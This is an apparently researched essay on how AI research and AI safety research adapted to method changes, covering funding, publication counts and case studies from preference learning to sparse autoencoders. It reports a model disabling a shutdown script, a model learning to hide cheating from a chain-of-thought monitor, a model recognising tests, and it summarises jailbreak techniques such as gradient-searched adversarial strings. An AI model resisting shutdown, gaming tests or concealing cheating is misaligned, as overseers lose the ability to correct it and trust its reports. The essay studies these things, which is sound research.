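Ahmed and Wahed tried to work out how much of the companies' rise was due to deep learning. Their data cover 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences, ten of them on AI. For each AI conference, they used the 47 non-AI conferences to estimate how many papers each group of organisations would have published there without AlexNet. The estimates for the years before 2012 closely matched the real numbers, which is some reason to trust the estimates for later years.

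| Organisations | Papers per AI conference per year, compared with the estimate |
|---|---|
| 46 large technology companies | +44.5 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 | +40.2 |
| Universities ranked 51–100 | +4.2 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 101–200 | −0.1 (could be chance) |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14.3 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5.6 |

The first two rows overlap because a paper with authors at both Google and Stanford counts in each. Joint papers with universities account for most of the companies' gain, and companies worked far more with the top 50 universities than with those ranked 301–500. The losses in the last two rows are relative to the estimate, so those universities may have published more papers than before but fewer than estimated.

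The gap was small until 2014 and much larger from 2016. By 2019 the large technology companies were publishing about 180 more papers per AI conference than the estimate. Ahmed and Wahed link this timing to computing power. Few researchers trained networks on graphics cards before 2014, but over the next two years using 10 to 100 at once became common. Specialised chips such as Google's then allowed much larger training runs.

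Before 2012, the computing power that AI researchers used doubled about every two years, growing by about 40% a year. It then began doubling every 3.4 months, an increase of more than elevenfold each year. Training AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, cost Google DeepMind an estimated $35 million. Carnegie Mellon University's robotics laboratory, the largest in the world, had a total annual budget of $90 million.

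The need for computing power probably did little to slow the switch to deep learning at first, since AlexNet needed only two graphics cards. It mattered more later, when researchers who had already switched might still be unable to afford the experiments that others wanted to read about. The comparison with other conferences cannot fully separate the effect of computing power from that of the companies' other advantages, such as private data and high salaries.

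### Public grants

The broadest figures on government funding come from the OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, searched project abstracts from 13 funding agencies for AI terms. A project counted if its abstract contained a clear term such as "machine learning". An ambiguous term such as "neural network", which can also refer to part of a brain, counted only if another AI term appeared too.

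AI funding from agencies with comparable records rose from $525 million in 2008 to $2.2 billion in 2018, an average of about 15% a year. Much of the increase came late in the period. The total fell in 2014, two years after AlexNet, because AI funding fell at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research.

The OECD's figures do not show when AI grants moved to deep learning, but *Mapping the co-evolution of artificial intelligence, robotics, and the internet of things* (Börner, Scrivner and colleagues, 2020) gives some indication. The study used an algorithm to find "bursts", or sudden increases in how often a term appears, in 1,075 awards from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 7,414 papers, all labelled "artificial intelligence". In both the awards and the papers, the burst for "deep learning" began in 2014.

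Reviewing takes months, so researchers probably wrote the earliest of those proposals in 2013. The sample is small, though, and a burst may begin while only a small minority of awards mention the term. The order of events also varies between subjects. Börner and colleagues found a burst of papers on the internet of things (everyday devices connected to networks), then a burst of grants, then another burst of papers. In AI, the bursts of papers and grants were more mixed together.

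Medical funders moved later. *The National Institutes of Health funding for clinical research applying machine learning* found that 535 clinical projects using machine learning received $264 million in 2017, or 2% of what the NIH gave outside researchers for clinical work. The NIH began tracking AI as a separate funding category only in the financial year 2019, according to *National Institutes of Health–Funded Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Research, 2019‐2023*. That year began in October 2018, six years after AlexNet.

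A hypothetical case shows how the delays add up. A vision professor applies to the NSF in early 2013, a few months after AlexNet. The NSF aims to decide on most applications within six months, so a new student could start in September 2014. If the student submits a first paper to CVPR in November 2015, it would appear in June 2016. The student would graduate in about 2020, since an American doctorate usually takes five or six years.

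By CVPR 2016, nearly a quarter of paper titles already contained deep learning terms. Most researchers who had switched by then must have used existing grants, company money or equipment they already owned. New grants mattered more for sustaining the growth, because they paid for students who would publish over the following decade.

| Step | Time taken | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to the first major company purchase | 5 months | Google, March 2013 |
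| AlexNet to a burst of "deep learning" in NSF awards | 15 months to 2 years | Börner and colleagues |
| Grant application to decision | 6 months | NSF target |
| Submission to publication at CVPR | 7 months | Conference calendar |
| AlexNet to a large company presence at AI conferences | About 4 years | *The De-democratization of AI* |
| Start to end of a doctorate | 5 to 6 years | Usual length in the US |

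### The price of redirecting a scientist

Funders can also try to speed up a change by reserving money for a subject. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used NIH data to estimate how much money this takes. Most NIH grants fund projects that scientists propose themselves, but the agency also issues requests for applications, each of which sets aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children.

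Myers compared the text of each request with the earlier publications of scientists who might have applied. The similarity of two documents a and b is

similarity(a, b) = Σ_j w(j, a) × w(j, b)

where w(j, a) is the weight of topic j in document a. As Myers explains in an appendix, a topic's weight rises when the document uses it often and falls when it is common in the literature generally. Two documents that both discuss a rare virus therefore count as more alike than two that both discuss "patients".

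In Myers's model, scientists apply if the expected benefit outweighs the effort. The benefit depends on the money available and the likely number of competitors, and the effort is greater for topics further from a scientist's own work. Comparing how strongly applications respond to money and to this distance gives the amount of money needed to make up for a given distance.

Moving a scientist one standard deviation further from earlier work took four times as much funding. The abstract of a working-paper version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the increase as $1 million a year. One standard deviation is not very far. For a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine in the same species and testing a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

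In another version of the estimate, from Myers's *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), a scientist would want to expect about $4 million before changing direction by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides. Most applicants therefore already work close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to the topic affected the decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile of closeness.

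Myers measured what the grants achieved by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the request. Both effects faded after four to five years. Reserving the money may still have been worthwhile, because the scientists who applied for these grants seem to have been more productive, possibly by enough to outweigh the extra cost.

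These prices are probably too high for a field that has just had a method breakthrough. NIH staff told Myers that they often use requests to get work done on topics that scientists have neglected. After a breakthrough, many researchers want to move anyway, and they may gain citations by doing so. Biomedical researchers may also need new equipment costing over $100,000 an item, whereas early deep learning needed much less. But AI researchers may have well-paid offers from companies, which could push the price back up.

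### How much money and how many people work on AI safety?

Roughly 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 of them did technical research, and the rest worked on policy and other non-technical subjects. These are rough estimates based on staff numbers at known organisations, and they depend on which jobs count as safety work.

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking grants, lists the main philanthropic funders. The largest is Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The table shows the six funders on the list that expect to give the most in 2026 and were already operating in 2025. The amounts cover only AI safety, and many are the compiler's best guesses.

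| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | 70 |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $350 million | 13 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a part-owner of OpenAI | $0 | $250 million | 2 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million | 8 |
| SFF, funded by the investor Jaan Tallinn | $35 million | $30 million | 8 |
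| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | 2 |

These six funders gave about $535 million in 2025 and expect to give $1.75 billion in 2026. If they do, their giving will more than triple in one year, growing proportionally more than the number of safety staff did in three. Some of the money may be counted twice, because funders give to one another. Longview forecast its 2026 total by doubling what it moved in the first half of the year.

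Earlier figures are hard to compare with the bulletin's $400 million. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving* reports that the organisation spent only about $50 million on AI safety in 2024. Giving may have risen sharply, but probably not eightfold in one year. The bulletin's figure is the sum of public grants from two funds, one of which also covers other global catastrophic risks.

Governments and companies also pay for safety research. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, which has since become the UK AI Security Institute. In July 2025 the institute launched a £15 million fund for outside alignment research. AI companies employ many of the best-known safety researchers but usually do not publish their safety budgets, so any total for the field is incomplete.

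Much of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside this system. Safety papers rose from 1.0% of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2022 to 6.1% in 2025. Of the 954 safety papers from ICLR and ICML in 2026 whose text was available, only 150 had an identifiable link to a known safety organisation or funder. That count misses some links, and it leaves out reports and blog posts, where safety organisations publish much of their work. Even so, many academics seem to have taken up safety topics without a safety grant, just as vision researchers took up deep learning before new grants arrived.

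### Calls for proposals after ChatGPT and reasoning models

The dates of Coefficient Giving's calls for proposals give a rough idea of how quickly safety funders respond to changes in AI. In October 2021, it asked for alignment research on deep learning systems. In November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, it asked for benchmarks that test LLM agents on realistic tasks. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024. Five months later, Coefficient Giving opened a $40 million call for technical safety research in 21 areas, including whether models can hide information in their written reasoning.

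The shorter second delay may mean that the organisation had become faster, but two cases are too few to tell. Most of the 21 areas concerned LLMs in general, so staff may have planned much of the call before o1 appeared. The effect on spending is a little clearer, since Longterm Wiki reports that 68% of Coefficient Giving's safety money in 2024 went to evaluations and benchmarks, the subject of the 2023 call.

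Once a call is open, these funders can respond quickly. For the 2025 call, Coefficient Giving aimed to reply within two weeks to an expression of interest, a short outline that precedes a full proposal. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, with a deadline in January 2026, also began with expressions of interest. Lightcone Commons, a new fund, allowed two months in 2026 between its first deadline and its recommendations. Manifund, an online platform where individual grantmakers choose grants independently, can pay within days.

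Deciding what to ask for is the slower step. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes training placements with the funder, a trainee may write a section of a future funding call under a mentor's guidance. This usually involves a long literature review and conversations with many outside experts. Money can't speed up that work much or make a doctorate much shorter.

### Faster, more uniform, or both?

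Having a few flexible funders probably helps AI safety research change direction faster. Coefficient Giving can fund a new subject without waiting for a legislature or a large panel of academics to agree. Its two-week reply is much faster than the NSF's six-month target, though the comparison is a little unfair because the reply is to a short outline rather than a full proposal.

There is less direct evidence on uniformity, but the concentration of money is a reason to expect it. Coefficient Giving provided about 75% of the six funders' money in 2025 and should provide about 57% in 2026. The funders are also not as independent as they may appear. Tallinn funds SFF and is helping to start Lightcone Commons, which Moskovitz is also funding. If staff numbers stay the same, Coefficient Giving will have one employee for every $14 million it gives in 2026, and the OpenAI Foundation one for every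 $125 million. A mistaken view about which systems matter could therefore affect a large part of the field before anyone outside these funders could correct it.

Klinger and colleagues found that AI research involving companies covers a narrower range of topics than university research but has more influence. Companies concentrate on deep learning that needs large amounts of data and computing power. Kotseruba and colleagues found little difference between company and university topics within computer vision, so the narrowing may come mainly from the subjects that companies leave out, such as AI's effects on society.

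A few funders can also protect variety if they choose to. A programme officer can pay for an unfashionable approach that a panel would reject as unlikely to work. Coefficient Giving's 2025 call covered far more than evaluations. Manifund made slightly more grants than Coefficient Giving in 2025, but its 234 grants totalled only $6 million, or about $26,000 each. Whether this is enough to sustain alternative approaches depends on how the larger funders spend the rest of the money, and nobody seems to have compared the range of topics in funded and unfunded safety research.

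## What happened to AI safety research when AI's methods changed?

Safety researchers have generally responded faster to recent changes of method than to earlier ones. The safety lag is the time between a method breakthrough and the first substantial safety research on systems built with it. It was between one and four years after AlexNet and at most six months for LLMs trained to reason. Researchers still study most of the problems they described before LLMs existed. They have abandoned more of their methods and test sets than of those problems, though several of the abandoned methods and test sets already had serious faults before the systems changed.

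### From idealised agents to language models

In December 2014, two years after AlexNet, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced one of the field's first technical agendas in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). The agenda did not assume that advanced AI would use neural networks. In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that reliably do what their designers intend, agents that tolerate mistakes in their design, and a way to specify good values. One open problem was how an agent should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it can't yet prove. This kind of research, called agent foundations, studies idealised agents in the hope that the results will hold however people build AI.

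In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described the dangers of AI in terms of machine learning. Their main example was a cleaning robot. It might knock over a vase because going round it takes longer (a negative side effect), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). The other three problems were supervising a system when checking its work takes a lot of time or money, letting it explore without doing damage, and keeping it safe in surroundings unlike those it learned in. MIRI had started a similar project. Its *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, based on a 2016 talk, lists six problems with highly capable systems, including negative side effects.

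Researchers then needed something to experiment on. In November 2017, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind released *AI Safety Gridworlds*, eight tiny worlds where an agent moves from square to square. In several of them, the agent's reward differs from a hidden score that measures whether it behaved as its designers wanted. Leike and colleagues accepted that the worlds were very simple, but argued that an agent that misbehaves even there is unlikely to behave safely anywhere more complicated.

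In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues describe the field just before ChatGPT. They collected papers from arXiv and posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, and used software to group them into five clusters of similar texts. The last column below gives the total number of articles credited to each cluster's five most prolific authors. This total is an upper limit because any article that two or more of them wrote together would be counted more than once.

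| Cluster | Articles | Share of total | Credited to the top five authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | 31% | Up to 45% |
| Value alignment (learning what people want) | 670 | 21% | Up to 25% |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output) | 593 | 19% | Up to 13% |
| Agent alignment (systems that act, usually trained by reinforcement learning) | 567 | 18% | Up to 29% |
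| AI governance | 383 | 12% | Up to 18% |

Kirchner and colleagues gave LLMs as the typical example of a tool, as opposed to a system that acts. Developers have since turned LLMs into agents, so a single system can now raise the problems of both clusters.

Foundations was the oldest cluster and still the largest in 2022, but its share seems to have fallen sharply since. Arb Research, a research firm that reviews technical safety work every year, listed about 800 links for the year to November 2025. Only 10 were under agent foundations, and 65 were under all theoretical agendas combined. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) counted papers at three large machine-learning conferences and found that 27 of the 2,328 safety papers since 2019 were on agent foundations. These figures exaggerate the decline because theorists publish mainly on the Alignment Forum, which supplied much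 of Kirchner and colleagues' data but is not included in the conference count.

MIRI itself had largely left the subject by then. By MIRI's account, it concentrated on agent foundations from 2013, pursued more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020, and later made policy and communications its priority. Abram Demski's *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) reports that MIRI eliminated its agent foundations team as part of this last change. MIRI (2024) changed its priorities because it had concluded that alignment research was progressing far too slowly to prevent disaster, and that only an international halt to the most advanced AI research was likely to help. The reason was not that LLMs had made the mathematics irrelevant.

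### How fast did safety research grow?

The answer depends heavily on what people count as safety research.

| What was counted | Period | Change | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum posts and arXiv papers (Kirchner and colleagues) | 2017–2022 | Under 20 to over 400 a year | Over 80% |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2019–2025 | 9 to 744 a year | 109% |
| Safety articles in all academic fields (ETO) | 2018–2023 | Up 312% | 33% |

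The last row comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total for those six years at about 45,000 articles, or 2% of AI research. By comparison, the three conferences published only 215 safety papers from 2019 to 2023. ETO trained software to find anything close to AI safety or security, so its count presumably includes much work on ordinary reliability. ETO's *AI safety*, which has newer figures, reports that the number of articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, and the number with Chinese authors by 365%.

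An apparent collapse in research can also be a counting error. Kirchner and colleagues' first count of alignment papers on arXiv dropped dramatically after 2019 only because they had started from a list someone else had compiled in 2020. The drop disappeared when they trained software to recognise alignment papers and searched again.

The conference count is the best evidence of when most researchers responded to LLMs. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, safety's share of accepted papers was still only 1.5% in 2023 but rose to 4.2% in 2024. Authors submitted the 2024 papers about ten to eighteen months after ChatGPT's release. Topics changed at the same time. Adversarial robustness, which is research on making systems resist deliberately misleading inputs, was the largest category from 2020 to 2022, but interpretability overtook it in 2023. Tests for dangerous capabilities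 and research on deception grew from almost nothing.

### Estimating the safety lag

The safety lag measures when a field's pioneers moved, and most researchers move later. There is no agreed standard for "substantial" research, so the table gives an early and a later candidate for each breakthrough.

| Breakthrough | Early safety research | Lag | Later candidate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, October 2012 | Adversarial images, December 2013 | 14 months | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | 44 months |
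| DeepMind's Atari-playing network, December 2013 | *Concrete Problems*, June 2016 | 30 months | Learning Atari games from human preferences, June 2017 | 42 months |
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Preference training of GPT-2, September 2019 | −8 months | Anthropic's general assistant for alignment research, December 2021 | 19 months |
| OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Apollo Research's tests for scheming, published with the model | 0 months | OpenAI's study of monitoring written reasoning, March 2025 | 6 months |

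The lag is negative because OpenAI researchers were already experimenting on GPT-3's smaller predecessor. Measured from the transformer's publication in June 2017, the lag for the same research is 27 months.

Safety research on LLM agents also began quickly, though agents have no obvious starting date. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, ARC Evals, now called METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources. Arb Research's 2025 review lists 13 outputs on measuring how well AI systems work autonomously and 22 on control, which means getting useful work from an AI that may be trying to undermine its supervisors.

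The lag fell clearly across the later candidates, from 44 months to 6. This is partly because the companies building the systems now employ safety researchers and give some outsiders access before release. No academic could have tested o1 before OpenAI made it available. The later changes were also smaller. A reasoning model is still an LLM, so researchers could run many of their existing tests on it. A breakthrough from outside these companies, or one that replaced neural networks altogether, might bring back a lag of years.

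A short lag is also weak evidence that the research is good. Apollo's first tests of o1 could show whether the model was capable of simple scheming, but not whether it would scheme in real use. The OpenAI study was more informative. It used one model to read another's chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before answering, and caught the second model cheating on programming tasks. When the researchers penalised the suspicious thoughts, that model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

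### What researchers can lose

A change of method affects some parts of a research programme more than others. A problem statement, such as "how do we stop an agent from causing needless damage?", can survive almost any change. *AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey from the LLM period, still has a section on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a formal model from 2016 in which a robot learns a person's goals by working with them.

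A formal result, such as a theorem about when an agent will accept interruption, stays true, but its assumptions may no longer describe any system people use. A method may need inputs that the new system lacks. Test sets usually transfer worst. For example, photographs used to test an image classifier can't be used to test a text-only chatbot. Researchers can take their skills and judgement to new systems if they keep working in the field.

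The following four lines of work all began before LLMs.

### Learning from human preferences

In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to train agents on goals that nobody could easily write down as a reward. They showed people pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which showed better behaviour. A neural network then learned to predict a reward for every moment, using the formula

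P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

where R(A) is the total predicted reward for clip A. If the totals are 3 and 1, the network predicts that people will prefer A with probability 0.88. Training adjusts the predicted rewards to make people's actual choices as likely as possible, while the agent learns by reinforcement to earn the predicted reward. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, and the method also worked on several Atari games.

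Moving this to LLMs took surprisingly few changes. In 2019 Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI asked people to compare passages written by GPT-2 instead of video clips. They kept the reward predictor but subtracted a penalty from its score:

total reward = r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

Here r is the predicted reward for response y to prompt x, π(y|x) is the probability that the model now gives that response, π₀(y|x) is the probability before this training, and β sets the strength of the penalty. A response that has become ten times as likely has 2.3β subtracted from its reward. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that the reward predictor scores too highly.

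By 2022 preference learning was central to making LLMs useful. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI combined it with training on human-written answers. People preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the field's assumptions about human values, chose four founding papers with over 1,000 citations each. One is Christiano and colleagues' paper on Atari and simulated robots, and the other three apply preference learning to LLMs.

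Preference learning is therefore also the main case of safety research helping to create the next generation of systems. Dung and Mai (2026) explain in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that an LLM is often erratic and bad at following instructions after only its initial training, and that preference learning makes it both easier to use and safer. It costs little to add, so developers now include it by default. It is uncertain how much of ChatGPT's success came from preference learning, because training on written answers alone already makes an LLM much more helpful. Tom Brown and Dario Amodei, who wrote the 2017 paper with four others, were also the first and last named authors on the GPT-3 paper three years later.

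Very little of this line of research was lost except its test cases, Atari games and simulated robots. Its main flaw also carried over. One of the 2017 robots was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to put its hand between the ball and the camera, which looked like grasping to the people judging it. Dung and Mai note that training LLMs this way still relies on people recognising good work.

### Adversarial images and jailbreaks

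In December 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to a photograph too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify it. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues soon found a quick way to produce such images:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

L is the network's error on image x, and the gradient ∇ₓL shows how that error responds to each pixel. The attacker changes every pixel's value by the same small amount ε, in whichever direction increases the error. Together, these small changes have a large effect on the output.

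The main defence was to generate these images during training and teach the network to classify them correctly. Researchers proposed dozens of other defences, and most were weak. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from papers that ICLR had just accepted. Seven worked mainly by making the gradient useless to the attacker. The three researchers modified their attacks and broke six of these completely and the other partly.

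In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved that averaging a classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of an image guarantees that small enough changes to the image won't change the answer. The theorem still holds, but it doesn't help much against a jailbreak, a prompt that gets an LLM to do something its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreaker can rewrite the whole request, and the guarantee covers only small changes.

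The attacks adapted better than the defences. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues, including Carlini and Kolter, used gradients to search for strings of odd characters that made LLMs answer harmful requests. Text can't be changed by a tiny amount as an image can, so they used the gradient to suggest replacement characters and tested which worked best. Strings they found on freely available models often worked on commercial chatbots too. The original kind of attack also returned once LLMs could read images, because a slightly altered picture could make the model produce harmful text.

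Developers now defend models differently. According to Arb Research, they add layers such as classifiers and monitors around a model that may itself remain vulnerable. Dung and Mai observe that some jailbreaks still succeed despite enormous effort to prevent them. At the three machine-learning conferences, adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its faults) and safeguards account for 783 of the 2,328 safety papers, about a third. Not all of these descend from work on adversarial images, but the general problem clearly remains. LLMs made the guarantees about small pixel changes less relevant, but by 2018 most of the defences that researchers abandoned had already failed against the attacks they were designed to stop.

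### Side effects and gridworlds

How should a designer tell an agent not to break things, without listing everything it might break? In 2019 Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli proposed penalising actions that change what the agent could achieve later:

penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

Qᵢ(s, a) measures how well the agent could still pursue another goal i after taking action a in situation s. For each goal in a set, the penalty takes the difference between this value and the value if the agent did nothing, then adds up the differences. Designers can choose the goals at random.

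Suppose an agent gains 3 points by taking a short route that breaks a vase. One of the other goals involves the vase, and the agent could score 8 on it with the vase intact but 0 with it broken. The penalty for breaking the vase is therefore 8, which outweighs the 3 points, so the agent goes around the vase without anyone having to tell it that vases matter.

This worked in gridworlds, and in 2020 Turner and colleagues got good results in larger worlds where patterns grow and move. But researchers had already found a problem with comparing actions to doing nothing. In an example by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, an agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the agent did nothing, the vase would fall off the end and break. A badly designed penalty encourages the agent to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

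The formula is hard to use on an LLM agent because nobody has the Q values. An agent that can write software and send email can affect so many things that estimating how each action changes its ability to pursue many other goals would take a great deal of computation. LLMs may also need the penalty less because their training text includes a great deal about what people value. An agent asked to free up disk space, for example, can often infer that its user wants to keep the family photographs.

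Side-effect measures seem to have nearly disappeared as a separate subject. None of the 17 categories in the conference count is about side effects, nor is any active agenda in Arb Research's review, although some of the 11 outputs it lists on safe reinforcement learning may deal with them. The change of method explains much of this loss. The conveyor belt problem was a real fault in these measures, but researchers were making progress on it when attention moved to LLMs.

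The ideas behind the gridworlds have lasted better than the gridworlds themselves. In one, a supervisor punishes the agent for taking a forbidden shortcut but is sometimes away. A safe agent should behave the same whether or not the supervisor is there. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with an LLM, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%, apparently because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%.

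They used activation steering, which adds or subtracts a pattern in a model's internal activity. Turner had helped develop the technique for LLMs in 2023. So the field kept a good deal of skill from this line of work even as it stopped using the penalty.

### Corrigibility and shutdown

A corrigible AI lets people correct it or switch it off. This is hard to guarantee for an agent that pursues a goal, because it will usually achieve less if someone switches it off. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong studied a proposal to cancel out this incentive. The agent values outcomes by U_N while it is working normally, and by U_S + θ if someone presses its shutdown button, where

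θ = E[U_N | not pressed] − E[U_S | pressed]

If the agent expects 100 from carrying on and 10 from shutting down, θ is 90. It then expects 100 either way and has no reason to stop anyone from pressing the button.

The agent also has no reason to keep the button working. If the button breaks, the agent expects 99 units if it repairs the button and 100 if it doesn't, so it leaves the button broken. Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that would preserve its own shutdown mechanism and build the same mechanism into any agents it created. They concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements.

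A 2016 theorem by Laurent Orseau and Armstrong was more encouraging. They showed that people can repeatedly interrupt an agent trained with Q-learning, a kind of reinforcement learning, without teaching it to avoid interruptions. This works because Q-learning updates its estimates using the best available next action, whether or not the agent takes it. Developers mostly train LLMs with other algorithms, which learn from the actions the model took, so the theorem, though still true, covers few of the systems that now cause concern.

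LLMs made experiments possible. In 2025 Palisade Research gave several models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 disabled the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that the models they tested complied once the instructions were clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. That suggests the models were confused about their instructions rather than trying to survive, although Palisade's later tests still found some resistance under clearer wording.

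Researchers are still working on corrigibility. Arb Research lists 19 outputs on it for 2025, and its website, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), counts six agendas on keeping an AI corrigible, compared with 24 on specifying human values. One recent proposal is the "POST agent", which has no preference between being shut down earlier and later. Elliott Thornley and colleagues trained simple versions in gridworlds in 2024. Dung and Mai suggest keeping POST agents in reserve in case resistance to shutdown becomes a serious problem with current training methods.

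The 2015 proposals failed for reasons unrelated to deep learning. But LLMs made them harder to apply even in part, because nobody writes an LLM's goals as an explicit formula that researchers could add a correction like θ to.

### The sparse autoencoder decision

Researchers can also abandon a method while AI systems stay much the same. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were a leading tool in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from its internal computations. An SAE is a small extra network that takes a list of numbers x from inside an LLM, rewrites it as a much longer list f, and then tries to reconstruct x from f. A standard version trains it to minimise

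|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

where x̂ is the reconstruction, no fᵢ can be negative, and λ sets a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hoped that each number still active would stand for a single concept, such as a city or a programming error.

Anthropic published influential results with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in October 2023. By April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale up SAEs and study their basic properties. The team spent much of that year trying to improve them.

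In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task, detecting harmful requests to an LLM from its internal activity. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They compared SAEs with a linear probe, a much older and simpler tool that takes a weighted sum of the numbers representing that activity and checks whether it passes a threshold.

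The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar examples. A classifier using a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. One using about 20 features could, but it did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar examples. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes applied to the reconstruction x̂ also did worse than probes applied to the original x, which suggests that the SAEs had discarded information needed for the task.

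Smith and colleagues said this result alone would not have changed their plans, but other groups had reached similar conclusions. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match SAEs even at spotting faults in datasets, one of the uses that had looked promising. The DeepMind team decided to move some of its effort from SAEs to other subjects, including models that write out long reasoning and models deliberately trained to deceive. It kept SAEs as a tool for finding unexpected things inside a model.

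Later evidence supports the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs found only 7–9% of those features, while explaining about 71% of the variation in the data. Reconstruction quality, which many researchers had been trying to improve, was therefore poor evidence that an SAE had found the right features.

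The transformer had not changed, so this was mainly a fault in the method. Changes in AI added to the pressure, as Google DeepMind says most existing interpretability techniques struggle with agents, complex environments and long chains of thought. But researchers could have compared SAEs with linear probes much earlier, and the team says it would have learned faster if it had judged SAEs by practical tasks from the start.

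Research on SAEs continued after the DeepMind team's decision. Arb Research lists 44 outputs on SAEs and related methods for the year to November 2025, more than for any other interpretability agenda, though researchers may have started many of these before DeepMind announced the decision. The DeepMind team found that its members' skills carried over well to other safety problems.

### Losses in the four lines of work

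| | Human preferences | Adversarial images | Side effects | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | Survived | Survived in a broader form, as jailbreaks | Survived, with little direct research | Survived |
| Formal results | The formula for predicting choices is still in use | Still true, but do not cover most jailbreaks | Penalties still well defined, but hard to compute for LLM agents | Still true, but cover few current systems |
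| Methods | Survived with small changes | Attacks adapted; many defences abandoned | Mostly abandoned | Early proposals failed; POST agents in reserve |
| Test sets | Atari games and simulated robots dropped | Lists of harmful requests replaced photographs for testing chatbots | Gridworlds mostly dropped | Some gridworlds still in use, alongside new tests for LLMs |
| People's skills | Moved to LLM training | Moved partly to jailbreaks | Moved partly to LLM safety | Partly scattered when MIRI closed its team |
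| Main reason for losses | Change of method | Flawed defences, then change of method | Mostly change of method | Unsolved problems, then change of method |

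## Do today's safety methods work on a different kind of model?

Researchers have applied several tools built for studying transformers to other neural networks that process text. Some worked unchanged, others needed new equations, and a few gave results that are hard to interpret. Reading a model's chain of thought is more fragile because it relies on a limit in the transformer's design, which developers can relax while still building transformers. Behavioural tests can be run on almost any system, but their results mean less if the system can tell that it is being tested.

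### How a recurrent model differs from a transformer

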